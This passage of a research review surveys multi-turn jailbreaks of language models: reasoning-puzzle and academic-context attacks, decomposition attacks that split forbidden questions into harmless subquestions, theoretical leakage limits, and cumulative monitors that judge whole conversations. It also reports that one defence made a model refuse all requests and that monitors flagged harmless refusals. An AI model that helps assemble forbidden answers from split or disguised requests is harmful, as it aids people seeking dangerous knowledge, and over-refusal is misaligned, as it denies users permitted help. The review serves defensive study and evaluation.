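Ying and colleagues tried four defences designed for single-message attacks, and the self-reminder was the most effective. This modestly supports the explanation, since a reminder to check the reply should help if the model would otherwise overlook what it is writing. Even with the reminder, about half of the HarmBench attacks succeeded.

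All these rates depend on a language model as judge, which was instructed to decide whether the reply contained unsafe content but not whether it fulfilled the original request. This could easily inflate the results of an attack based on reasoning tasks, because a reply can discuss the causes and consequences of a crime in an unsafe way without helping anyone to commit it. *Analogy-based Multi-Turn Jailbreak against Large Language Models* gives an example from Crescendo, in which Llama Guard 3 flagged the final reply as unsafe although it was not the kind of text the attacker had requested.

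Ying and colleagues also had a judge model rate harmfulness from 0 to 10, and the ratings rose as conversations got longer. This suggests that the replies were not all borderline, but the ratings still come from a model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares how different automatic judges interpret the same replies, using the output of existing attacks.

### Analogies and professional settings

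Other attacks change the form of the task without giving the model a problem to solve. In one that Wu and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, the conversation starts with harmless texts in a fixed layout, and only the last turn applies that layout to the harmful subject. The attack succeeded 93.3% of the time on average across six models and two lists of requests. Most of these models are now old, but they included DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers.

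Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to what the model has seen earlier in the conversation. In a small test with ten harmful requests, they compared conversations that differed only in whether the early turns contained sensitive words. The model was more likely to refuse the last request when those words were present, and more likely still when the conversation already contained a refusal. Unlike a RACE puzzle, this attack has to introduce the harmful subject in its last question, where a per-turn check might find it.

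A professional setting can have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues placed 50 harmful requests, ten from each of five categories, in five kinds of context and gave all 250 combinations to Claude Sonnet 4.5. No context worked best for every category. They suggest that models learn in pre-training which requests usually occur in which settings, and become more willing to comply when a request fits its setting. On this account, as in the first explanation, the weakness comes from pre-training. They rescaled the scores within each category so that the best context always got 100 and the worst 0, so the results show only which context did best in each category, and a score of 100 may stand for a rather mediocre attack.

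Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, also found that specialist texts made models more willing to answer harmful requests in the same field. Discussions of AI safety research made models more willing across all the categories tested. They used this finding to build an attack that starts with an academic discussion and later places the harmful request inside it. The attack succeeded on 93 of 100 requests with GPT-5.2 and on all 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and four other models. Older multi-turn attacks succeeded 11% to 48% of the time on the Claude models.

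Some of this success came from trying eight versions of each harmful question and keeping the reply with the highest harm score. With a single version, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 54% on GPT-5.2 but stayed at 100% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge was again a language model, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that extracting the relevant claims from a long conversation for scoring may make those claims look more harmful than they were in context.

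The same researchers provide the most direct evidence that form matters, although it comes from 20 requests to one small model, Qwen3-8B. They measured its attention weights, which determine how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. When a harmful request kept its original wording after a long academic discussion, the sensitive words still received a lot of weight. The weight dropped when the request also took an academic form. The length of the conversation therefore did not explain the effect by itself. Attention weights are only a rough indication of what causes a reply.

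Developers can't simply block these contexts, because chemists, doctors and security researchers need them for legitimate work. In Hung and colleagues' first experiments, input filters on the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models blocked some scientific abstracts before the conversation reached a harmful request. Their own defence used a separate model to specify which parts of a question the tested model should answer and which it should not. This reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 100% to 61%, but caused Llama 3 8B to refuse everything. Fine-tuning on examples of such partial answers avoided the blanket refusals, and reduced the rate to 66% on Qwen and from 83% to 74% on Llama.

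### Whether reasoning models are safer

If reasoning tasks hide requests, models that reason better might be more or less vulnerable. A better reasoner is more likely to solve the puzzle and produce the forbidden content, but it is also better able to work out the puzzle's purpose. OpenAI trained its o1 model with the second possibility in mind, using deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it replies.

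Ying and colleagues attacked three reasoning models with the AdvBench subset. RACE succeeded on 82% of requests with o1 and 92% with DeepSeek R1, about the same as with GPT-4 (86%) and GPT-4o (94%). Ying and colleagues report that o1 had resisted weaker attacks better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its training seems to have helped against attacks other than RACE. Even without an attack, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking complied with 20% of the direct requests (ten of 50), compared with 2% (one of 50) for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But these two models are from different generations and differ in more than their reasoning.

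A fairer comparison uses one model with its reasoning switched on and off. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) does this with four sizes of Qwen3, using harmful requests sent directly. With reasoning off, the shares of unsafe answers were 47.1%, 31.7%, 16.4% and 18.3%, in order from the smallest model to the largest. With reasoning on, they were 52.8%, 40.8%, 18.9% and 20.0%. The increase for the largest model could be due to chance. When unsafe content in the visible reasoning was also counted, the increase was larger, between 5 and 13 points, and clear at all four sizes.

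These are small models, and the requests were not disguised. In a separate test, Latif and colleagues reworded the requests in 20 styles. The most effective style for each model size got harmful answers to 93% to 95% of requests without reasoning, which left little room for an increase, and 98% to 99% with reasoning.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that switching reasoning on made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply with both harmless and harmful requests, but made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. The models made the same decision with and without reasoning on between 70% and 97% of the requests.

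They also looked at when the model decides whether to refuse. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning, and it could usually predict a refusal, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then cut the written reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model write several final replies from that point. The replies nearly always agreed on whether to refuse.

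This counts against part of Ying and colleagues' explanation. If the decision is mostly fixed before the visible reasoning begins, solving the problem can't be what makes the model overlook the harmful request. The form of the task could still mislead the model while it processes the question. However, Ri and colleagues studied single requests, and a RACE conversation gives the model several questions to process. The o1-preview example from Ren and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because the written reasoning identified the harmful purpose and the model answered anyway.

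There is also evidence that reasoning helps, although most of it comes from other kinds of attack. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns, for example with misleading suggestions. Most resisted significantly better than models without a reasoning stage, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine to some extent. The study tested whether models hold to a position under pressure, which is a different skill from recognizing a disguised task.

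*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that made decisions using records with false information planted in them. A fast version of GPT-6 Luna that decides without reasoning was misled 51.04% of the time when instructed to treat the records cautiously. GPT-6 Luna with about 30 tokens of reasoning, roughly a sentence or two, was misled 4.17% of the time. A little reasoning helped a lot, but the attacker was trying to cause a wrong decision, not get a forbidden answer.

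*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) gives an example closer to what deliberative alignment is meant to achieve. An attacker wrote the opening of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning in a tone that accepted the harmful request. The model's own reasoning then compared the request with OpenAI's policy, and the model refused. This agrees with the tests by Ri and colleagues, where GPT-OSS-20B was the model that reasoning made more cautious. But the policy check only had to match an openly harmful request to a forbidden category, and a puzzle would give it much less to match.

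Successful attacks are also more useful against more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse Anthropic's models do on ordinary benchmarks under 28 different jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning than on those that needed only recall. If RACE behaves like these jailbreaks, its roundabout questions would make weak models' answers much worse but have little effect on those of strong models.

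Latif and colleagues distinguish reasoning ability from reasoning directed at safety, which makes sense of these mixed results. Training a model to solve problems does not by itself train it to question them, so developers have to train it deliberately to reason about safety. The researchers tried this with VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained for reasoning, using only 30 example requests, half harmful and half harmless. They rewarded it for refusing the harmful requests and helping with the harmless ones. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below that of the model from which VibeThinker was made, and its score on a mathematics test hardly changed (from 93.0% to 92.5%). The safety test used direct requests and the same judge as the training, and it did not measure whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

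## The view that permitted answers add up to a forbidden one

In October 2024, Glukhov and colleagues argued that an attacker can succeed even against a model that makes no mistakes. In the last two explanations, the attacker succeeds because the model is at fault. Either its safety training missed some topics or the form of a question misled it, and a better model would have refused.

Their argument depends on two features of knowledge. People can combine facts to work out new ones, as the employee did with the hall, the leave rule and the courier. Much knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it serves both good and bad purposes. A fraudster and a charity volunteer may both ask how to gain an older person's trust, and a model can't help one and refuse the other if they use the same words. A perfectly robust model would never give a forbidden answer, however an attacker worded the request. It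 would still answer this question, because the answer is permitted, and the fraudster would have one more piece of what he needs.

### Two ways of scoring an attacker

The security adversary wants a forbidden output, and scores 1 if he gets one and 0 if he doesn't. Glukhov and colleagues assume that he and the developer both know which outputs are forbidden, because anyone can check whether a given output is forbidden.

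By this definition, Crescendo and ActorBreaker are security adversaries even though they take several turns, because their judges look for a harmful reply.

The inferential adversary, who only wants to learn the answer, may ask the model a fixed number of questions, k. The adversary's score is how much information all the replies leak together.

### Splitting the question and collecting the answers

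In the decomposition attack, the attacker model writes a few subquestions, each of which must make sense alone. It extracts the part of each of the tested model's replies that bears on the harmful question, adds it to its notes, and uses the notes to write another round of subquestions. After the last round, the attacker model answers the harmful question itself.

Each subquestion goes to the tested model in a separate session, so earlier replies can't influence later ones. The attack doesn't need the gradual escalation that Crescendo uses. A defender would need a stateful monitor, which remembers earlier requests, to judge the subquestions together.

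Only some forbidden answers can be assembled from permitted ones. The employee can infer the date from hall bookings, but questions about rooms and couriers would never tell him the product's price. In the peer-reviewed 2025 version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues describe similar limits on the attack. Some subquestions were impossible to answer, such as those about a computer program that the attacker model had forgotten to include. In other cases the harmful question asked for a single fact, so there was nothing to split and the attacker model simply asked it again. The researchers suspect that such questions were more common in chemistry and lowered the results there.

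### How much a set of replies gives away

To score the attacker, Glukhov and colleagues compare his confidence in the correct answer before and after the attack:

leakage = p(after) × ln[p(after) / p(before)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and multiplying the result by 1.44 converts it to bits. This measure counts the gain when an attacker who had already guessed correctly becomes much surer. Checking only whether the attacker now picks the right answer would be simpler but would miss that gain.

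The logarithm alone would record such changes, but it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An attacker whose confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 2.20, and so does one whose confidence rises from 0.001 to 0.009, because both have become nine times as confident. But the second attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying the logarithm by the final confidence gives 1.98 for the first attacker and 0.02 for the second.

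A less precise version of the launch example shows how the measure behaves when replies combine. Suppose the launch is equally likely to be on any of the 30 days in June. The hall is booked on every third day (the 3rd, the 6th and so on), the sales team cannot take leave from the 10th to the 18th, and the display stands are on site from the 17th to the 26th.

| Replies the employee has | Days left | p(after) | Log ratio | Leakage |
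|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall only | 10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Leave only | 9 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| Stands only | 10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Hall and leave | 3 | 0.33 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| All three | 1 | 1.00 | 3.40 | 3.40 |

The only day that fits all three replies is the 18th. The log ratios of the separate replies add up to the log ratio for all three, but the leakages do not. The separate leakages are 0.11, 0.13 and 0.11, and their sum, 0.35, is about a tenth of what the replies leak together. A firm that measured each reply by itself would probably clear all three.

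The measure also differs from mutual information, the standard quantity in information theory, which counts increased confidence in any answer. If the employee became wrongly certain that the launch was on the 12th, mutual information would record a large leak. Glukhov and colleagues count only confidence in forbidden answers, because the firm loses nothing from that mistake.

### Setting a limit on leakage

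A developer who accepts this account needs to limit how much a series of replies can reveal. Glukhov and colleagues call this information censorship. A defence provides it if the expected leakage from any k questions stays below a chosen limit ε for every attacker in a stated collection, whose members differ in their prior beliefs. The leakage is an expected value because the model's replies and the defence itself can vary at random.

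Checking every possible set of k questions would take far too long, so they prove a theorem about single questions. If no single question leaks more than ε, then

leakage from k questions ≤ kε + (a term for how far the replies depend on one another)

The second term measures dependence that remains once the attacker's answer to the harmful question is fixed. It is zero if, for example, that answer determines every reply. When it is zero, the total leakage is at most the sum of the leakage from the separate questions.

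The June example is consistent with this rule, even though no single reply leaked more than 0.13 and the three together leaked 3.40, not the 0.40 at most that those figures would suggest. This is because ε is the worst case over everything an attacker might already know, and the employee who starts with 30 equally likely days is only one possible attacker. Another might have heard that the managing director is abroad from the 10th to the 17th. He has 22 days left, and from the leave rule alone he can work out that the launch is on the 18th, which is a leak of ln 22, or 3.09. If the firm wants protection against him too, ε is at least 3.09 and the limit for three questions is at least 9.27.

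The theorem therefore holds, but it is of no practical use in this example, because nobody can learn more than 3.40 about 30 equally likely days. It also assumes that the attacker has fixed the questions in advance, whereas in the decomposition attack the attacker model writes its second round of questions after reading the replies to the first.

### Answering at random

Glukhov and colleagues also propose a defence that in theory provides information censorship. They adapted it from randomised response, a survey technique for sensitive subjects. Chance partly determines what each person reports, so nobody can be sure what any one answer means, but the surveyors can still estimate the totals.

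In the version for language models, the user gets the model's reply with probability t and otherwise gets a blank or another harmless text. The developer sets t to ε divided by the largest leak that any single question could cause, up to a maximum of 1. If that leak is 3.09, as it was for the attacker who knew about the director's trip, the assistant could answer only 16% of the time to keep each question's expected leakage below 0.5. To keep the total for three questions below 0.5, it could answer only about 5% of the time.

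The proof assumes that a blank reveals nothing, so the blanks have to be random. If the assistant withheld only the revealing replies, the employee could learn something by noticing which questions it refused.

The defence also can't stop someone from asking again. If each question has a 16% chance of getting a reply, an employee who asks about the leave rule twenty times has a 97% chance of getting at least one. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the limit for twenty questions is 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is more than there is to learn. A developer would also have to cap the number of questions per person and recognise the same person in a new account.

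A blank answer is useless to honest users, so the assistant keeps a share t of its usefulness to them wherever the developer applies this defence.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general result that covers every defence of this kind. They measure usefulness by how much an honest user learns about the answer to his own question. This can't exceed the sum of three quantities: ε; the uncertainty that would remain about his answer if one already knew the forbidden answer; and the amount by which the reply makes an attacker surer of permitted conclusions. For a caterer who needs to know the launch date, the second quantity is zero, because his answer is the forbidden one. It is much larger for a colleague who wants to know when the hall is free for repainting, because the launch date would tell him little about that.

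They conclude that proper defences will inevitably make replies less useful. The theorem limits how useful the replies can be, but the limit is low only for people whose questions overlap heavily with the forbidden one. It does not show how many such people there are, and the number probably varies a lot between subjects.

### The experiment

Glukhov and colleagues took their biology and chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. This format let them measure leakage by comparing the probability that the attacker model gave to the correct option before and after the attack. They used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions and left out any on which the attacker model already gave almost all the probability to one option.

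The tested model was Llama 3.1 70B, with Llama Guard 3 as its filter. Each attack had two rounds of three subquestions, and the researchers ran each attack five times per question. They compared it with an adapted version of PAIR, a jailbreak in which an attacker model keeps rewriting a single message until the tested model complies. The leakage figures below are means with standard errors.

| Attack and attacker model | Biology leakage | Chemistry leakage | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
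|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Decomposition, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, an attacker who starts by guessing among four options ends up about 81% sure of the right one with a score of 0.95, and about 55% sure with a score of 0.43.

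With the Mistral attacker, the difference was statistically significant for biology (p = 0.034) but not for chemistry (p = 0.317). The biology result is fairly weak evidence, because one of four tests could easily produce such a value by chance. The results with the Llama attacker are more convincing (p = 0.0055 for biology and p = 0.0004 for chemistry).

Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because it needs a single message to get past the filters and also draw a clear answer to a question the filters were chosen to block, and these aims conflict. Decomposition can gather a little information from every reply. PAIR is therefore a rather weak baseline, and attacks such as Crescendo might have been harder to outperform.

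It is also unclear how much of the gain came from outside help. The "before" probability comes from the attacker model's answer without any thinking. Splitting a question into parts often helps a model answer it even without outside help, so some of the measured leakage may come from the attacker model's own reasoning. A run in which it answered its own subquestions would show how much.

The 2025 version repeats the test on a larger scale, with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 computer security questions, three attacker models and four tested models. Glukhov and colleagues again found that decomposition leaked more on average and triggered fewer flags. One of the tested models was Llama 3.1 70B after unlearning, a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning had cut its score on the WMDP biology questions from 81.9% to 44.2%, where guessing gives 25%, but the attack worked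 about as well as before. Unlearning may have left intact the general knowledge needed to answer the subquestions, or much of the attack's gain may never have come from the tested model. The researchers lacked the resources to tune the unlearning, so a better-tuned version might have been more effective.

The same pattern appears in AI agents, newer systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that agents refused whole harmful tasks far more often than the same tasks split into pieces. Three safety classifiers rated about 97% of the pieces harmless.

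### The parallel with privacy

Privacy researchers had faced a similar problem with published data. According to Glukhov and colleagues, data holders at first removed names and other identifiers, or altered records so that several people looked alike. But a combination of ordinary details can belong to only one person. A staff survey without names may include only one woman in the Leeds office with twelve years' service, and anyone who knows her can pick out her answers.

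Cynthia Dwork proposed differential privacy in 2006. It adds a controlled amount of random noise to limit how much any one person's record can change the published results, so it doesn't depend on deciding which details are safe to publish. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change in AI safety, from judging single replies to limiting what all the replies reveal together.

The comparison explains why removing forbidden replies one by one may fail, but it gives less reason to think the remedy will work here. An average income that is off by a few pounds is still useful, whereas a blank or slightly wrong reply about the hall is not. Differential privacy also protects a clearly defined unit, one person's record, and its guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. Information censorship, by contrast, needs a list of forbidden answers and a specified set of attackers.

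Current assistants can also reveal private facts to people who aren't trying to extract them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the stored memories of invented users and had them handle everyday messages, such as hotel bookings and dinner invitations. Some of the memories pointed to a sensitive fact, such as the user having diabetes. A separate model then read only the reply and guessed what it revealed. If an assistant asks a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, a travel coordinator who reads the request can probably guess that the user has diabetes, even though the assistant never mentioned it.

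When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never stated the sensitive fact, but the fact was among the reader's top three guesses in 25.2% of cases. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 16.2% and 16.3%, and these models almost never stated the fact directly. Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the reader guessed correctly when the memories contained no such fact, so lucky guesses don't explain the figures. But they counted a case if any of five sampled replies gave the fact away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

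These leaks came from clues within one reply, so they are evidence only for the part of the argument about inference, not the part about collecting replies over time. Reducing them also made the replies less useful by a smaller amount than the theorem might suggest. The privacy instructions cut GPT-6.1-Sol's leak rate from 40.8% to 25.2%, while the share of replies that met all the needs of the task hardly changed, from 95.1% to 94.8%. The assistants had been adding considerate details that the tasks didn't require, so they could leave them out and still do the tasks almost as well. In the launch example, by contrast, the staff asked for the information that gives away the date.

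### Who decides what is forbidden

The theory begins with a set of forbidden questions and their forbidden answers. A firm with one secret date can write this down easily, but a developer who wants to prevent fraud, for example, would have to decide which pieces of knowledge count. The formula then adds up the attacker's confidence in every version of the forbidden answer, and a plan for a fraud has countless variations, unlike a multiple-choice question with one right option.

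In the experiments, classifiers largely made this decision, because the researchers kept the questions that Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe or, in the larger test, that either of two classifiers did. Glukhov and colleagues note that experts did not regard the WMDP questions and answers as explicitly dangerous knowledge, although developers might apply a stricter standard. The results therefore show that the attack recovers answers that a filter would block, but not how much those answers would help someone do harm.

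Huang and colleagues had an easier subject and still needed several steps to define a leak. They chose ten attributes, to do with health, religion or money, that people commonly consider private and that affect everyday behaviour. They counted an inference as a leak only if the task didn't require the information. Three models judged whether it did for 660 pairs of needs and tasks. The models agreed on 94.5% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the remaining 36 by hand.

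A long list of forbidden answers isn't a safe default either. In the general theorem, the forbidden question with the lowest ceiling limits how much an honest user can benefit, so adding to the list can lower that limit but never raise it.

### Whether anyone can calculate the worst case

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues considered an assistant that accepts only approved questions and gives only approved replies. Its developer could in principle check every combination, but the researchers thought there would be too many for this to be practical. With just 1,000 approved questions, there are 166 million sets of three and about 1.4 quadrillion sets of six.

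The theorem about single questions doesn't require this count, but the developer still needs to know the most that any one question could leak to any attacker in the collection. That maximum depends heavily on which attackers are included. An attacker who had given the true launch date a one-in-a-million chance would gain 13.8 nats from a reply that settled the matter, and one who had thought it even less likely would gain more. The developer therefore has to leave some attackers out to get a finite number, and there is no obvious rule for which ones to exclude.

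*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) takes a more practical approach. It measures leakage by mutual information, here the average number of bits one reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know, without weighting by the attacker's final confidence. By its formula, an attacker who accepts a failure rate of δ needs at least log₂(1/δ) / I queries, where I is the most that one query can leak. At 0.1 bits per query and a failure rate of 1%, the minimum is 67 queries, and halving the leak doubles that number.

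The formula can't hold in general. A single reply that settles a yes-or-no question leaks one bit and leaves no chance of error, but the formula gives seven queries for a failure rate of 1%. The derivation holds when there are enough possible answers (a little over 200 in this case) and the replies are independent once the answer is fixed. In tests on seven models, the number of queries needed by attacks that adapted to the replies was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage.

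For a developer who wants a guarantee, the harder problem is that information censorship needs an upper bound on leakage. All three methods used to estimate the leakage produce lower bounds, so the true leakage may be higher.

A lower bound can also be far too low if the person measuring doesn't know where to look. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models that refused every direct request for a secret number. Trained decoders could still recover at least part of the number from most models' ordinary replies to unrelated requests.

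## The view that the purpose shows only when turns are read together

The fourth explanation gives defenders more hope than the third because it implies that the sequence of turns reveals the attacker's purpose even when each turn looks harmless. The employee's questions about the hall, sales leave and couriers are suspicious together because a launch needs all three. A defender who checks the whole conversation could therefore stop him before he learns the launch date, without retraining the model or withholding the hall calendar from everyone else.

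Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Salami Slicing Threat*, give a simple mathematical version of this argument. The name comes from a fraud in which someone steals a large sum through many transfers too small to notice. Suppose a model refuses only when the latest message adds more than 3 units of harm to the conversation. An attacker who adds 2 units with each message is never refused, and the total reaches 20 after ten messages.

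Zhang and colleagues prove this for any threshold. If the attacker can always find a next message that adds more harm than some fixed minimum but less than the threshold, the conversation can reach any level of harm. The proof only divides the target level by the minimum step to get the number of messages, so the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Nobody has an exact scale of harm, and for some goals the attacker may run out of harmless-looking steps. The result also fails for a model that refuses based on the total harm rather than the harm added by the latest message, which is the remedy that the fourth explanation suggests.

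### Four ways of organising the purpose

Li and colleagues classify their 45 attack methods by how the attacker organises the harmful purpose, then work out how much of the interaction a defender needs to see to find it. Their widest observation scope covers linked conversations and linked sessions.

Many methods have more than one label, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 45.

| Way of organising the purpose | What the attacker does | Methods | Scope usually needed |
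|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Arranges the questions so that earlier turns make later ones look reasonable | 40 | One session |
| Strategy refinement | Keeps the same goal but plans or revises the approach to it | 32 | One session |
| Trajectory branching | Explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to guide the others | 8 | Linked conversations |
| Session splitting | Puts parts of the goal into separate sessions and combines the replies | 3 | Linked sessions |

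In the launch example, the employee who asks his three questions in one conversation is escalating. If the assistant refuses one of them and he changes his approach, he is also refining his strategy. He would be branching if he opened four conversations, tried a different approach to the date in each, and continued only those that went well. He would be splitting if he asked about the hall in one session and about leave in another. In each branch he is after the whole date, so a check on one branch might still find the purpose. A check on one split session would find only an ordinary question about a room or about leave.

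This scheme does not separate the three kinds of path. Li and colleagues label both ActorAttack, which goes through related topics, and RACE, which uses reasoning tasks, as escalation and refinement within one session. They also put *Imposter.AI* and *Speak Out of Turn*, which use subquestions, at session scope. But Glukhov and colleagues sent each subquestion to a separate session. Although their attack is not on the list of 45, it fits the definition of session splitting. What a defender needs to cover therefore depends more on how many sessions the attacker uses than on the kind of path.

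Two reviewers independently agreed on the labels for 40 of the 45 methods and settled the other five by discussion. The scopes are less certain, because Li and colleagues inferred them from the published descriptions without running a monitor. They judged that a monitor would need to see a whole session to detect 28 of the methods and linked conversations or sessions to detect 11. A single turn would be enough for the other six, including the one that Feng and colleagues introduced in *SEMA*. So even in a classification that emphasises the limits of per-turn checks, the purpose of some multi-turn attacks is visible in one turn.

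### When a cumulative monitor should stop the employee

A cumulative monitor is a stateful monitor for a single session. When a new request arrives, the monitor evaluates it together with the earlier ones, usually by giving the whole list a suspicion score. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor stops the conversation or sends it to a person for review. Otherwise the tested model answers, and the monitor repeats the process at the next turn. Li and colleagues point out that a defender who uses a whole session does not have to wait for it to end, because the monitor can update its assessment as turns arrive.

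The table applies this to the employee's questions about February, in the order he asked them.

| Turn | Requests so far | Possible days once the assistant answers | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | 4 | Allow |
| 2 | Hall, leave | 2 | Allow |
| 3 | Hall, leave, couriers | 1 | Stop before the reply |

The monitor should stop the conversation at the third question, before the assistant answers it, because stopping it afterwards would be useless. Stopping there leaves the employee with two possible days, the 18th and the 25th. Stopping him at the second question would leave him with four, but it would also stop everyone who wants to book the hall and take a holiday in the same month.

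If he had begun with the couriers, the monitor would have to stop him at the second question. A monitor that collects only the requests could link both couriers and halls to launches, but it couldn't detect that only one day was left, because that information is in the replies. The monitor should therefore cover the replies too, including the one the assistant is about to give.

This doesn't help the colleague who has to repaint the hall. His third question also leaves one possible day, although he hasn't tried to find out anything. The fourth explanation is useful to a defender only if the conversations of attackers and honest users differ in some way that a monitor can detect, such as the wording of the questions or the reasons people give for them, and whether they do has to be measured.

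### Tests on split-up tasks

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) published the best-known study of cumulative monitors, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks that includes jobs for AI agents, image requests and questions. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking steps, and attacks using these versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

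Their monitor, a small model with a carefully written prompt, evaluates each new step together with the earlier ones. It stopped 93% of the attacks, more than Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting cost by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed random tasks into the attacks and used an automated search for weaknesses. They conclude that defending against this kind of attack is "surprisingly easy" with such monitors.

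The 93% means little without the rate of false alarms, because a monitor that stopped everyone would score 100%. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured both in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using the agent tasks in DecomposedHarm, which comprise 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences. The harmful sequences have three to thirteen requests, typically seven. Because the data contains only the user's messages, the researchers had Google's open model Gemma 4 write the assistant's side, including any tool results.

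They then had several monitors score the conversations step by step from 1 to 10. For each monitor, they chose the most sensitive threshold that set off an alarm on at most 10% of the harmless sequences. The table gives the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, in per cent. The last column shows how often the first alarm came at the right time, as Pramod and colleagues define it. They chose the threshold for that column separately.

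| What the monitor judges | Harmful sequences caught | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's latest message alone | 78.4 | 33.4 |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the tasks | 95.6 | 16.6 |
| The assistant's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Quotations that another model call selects from the conversation | 93.2 | 49.5 |

Pramod and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' prompts. Two of these caught 94.4% and 94.9% of the harmful sequences, but they also stopped up to one in ten harmless ones. The original 93% result therefore seems to hold with a different monitor model.

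Showing a monitor the whole conversation raised the share caught by 17 points, which supports the fourth explanation. But a monitor with only the latest message already caught 78%, so in most of these sequences the purpose was visible without the earlier turns. One reason is that, as Pramod and colleagues found, the assistant often did something harmful several requests before the one that completed the goal. In one case it sent an email to trick people out of their passwords long before it forwarded the stolen data. The launch example has no comparable step. The assistant's messages may also have made the purpose easier to detect, since Gemma had the earlier conversation as input when it wrote each one and could refer back to it.

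### Alarms that come too early

Chen and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it comes at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that stops an attacker at his first, entirely ordinary question is therefore scored as correct. Pramod and colleagues instead define a harm window, which opens when the assistant first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the goal. They count alarms before the window as too early and alarms after it as too late.

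By this standard, the monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation gave its first alarm at the right time in only 17% of the harmful sequences, mostly because the alarm came early. This figure understates the monitor's performance, because most of its early alarms came on the user's message just before the assistant's first harmful step, which is where an alarm should come in the launch example. When Pramod and colleagues adjusted for this, the monitor did about as well as the one that judged the assistant's latest action, which was on time in 43% of sequences. They chose the thresholds for these timing figures on the same data they used for the test. With thresholds fixed in advance on other data, the share on time fell by about 12 points on average.

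At least half of the harmful sequences had no alarm at the right time, whichever monitor the researchers used. They inspected 21 of the early alarms and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to that point was harmful. How much an early alarm matters depends on what follows it. If a person reviews the conversation, the review takes a few minutes, but if the assistant refuses, it refuses someone whose requests so far could have come from an honest user.

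Another test suggests that the monitors react partly to the subject of a conversation. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations up to the assistant's first harmful step and then had the assistant refuse. The monitors that judged the assistant's actions should have flagged none of these conversations, but with most monitor models they flagged 28% to 48%. The monitor that judged intent gave the refusals 8.0 to 9.3 points out of 10 with nearly every model.

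These results come from simulated conversations, all written by one model. Other language models decided where each harm window opens, and two that labelled the same 40 conversations chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them. Pramod and colleagues add that a good score on their benchmark does not show how well a monitor would work against someone deliberately trying to evade it.

### Having the model or a filter follow the conversation

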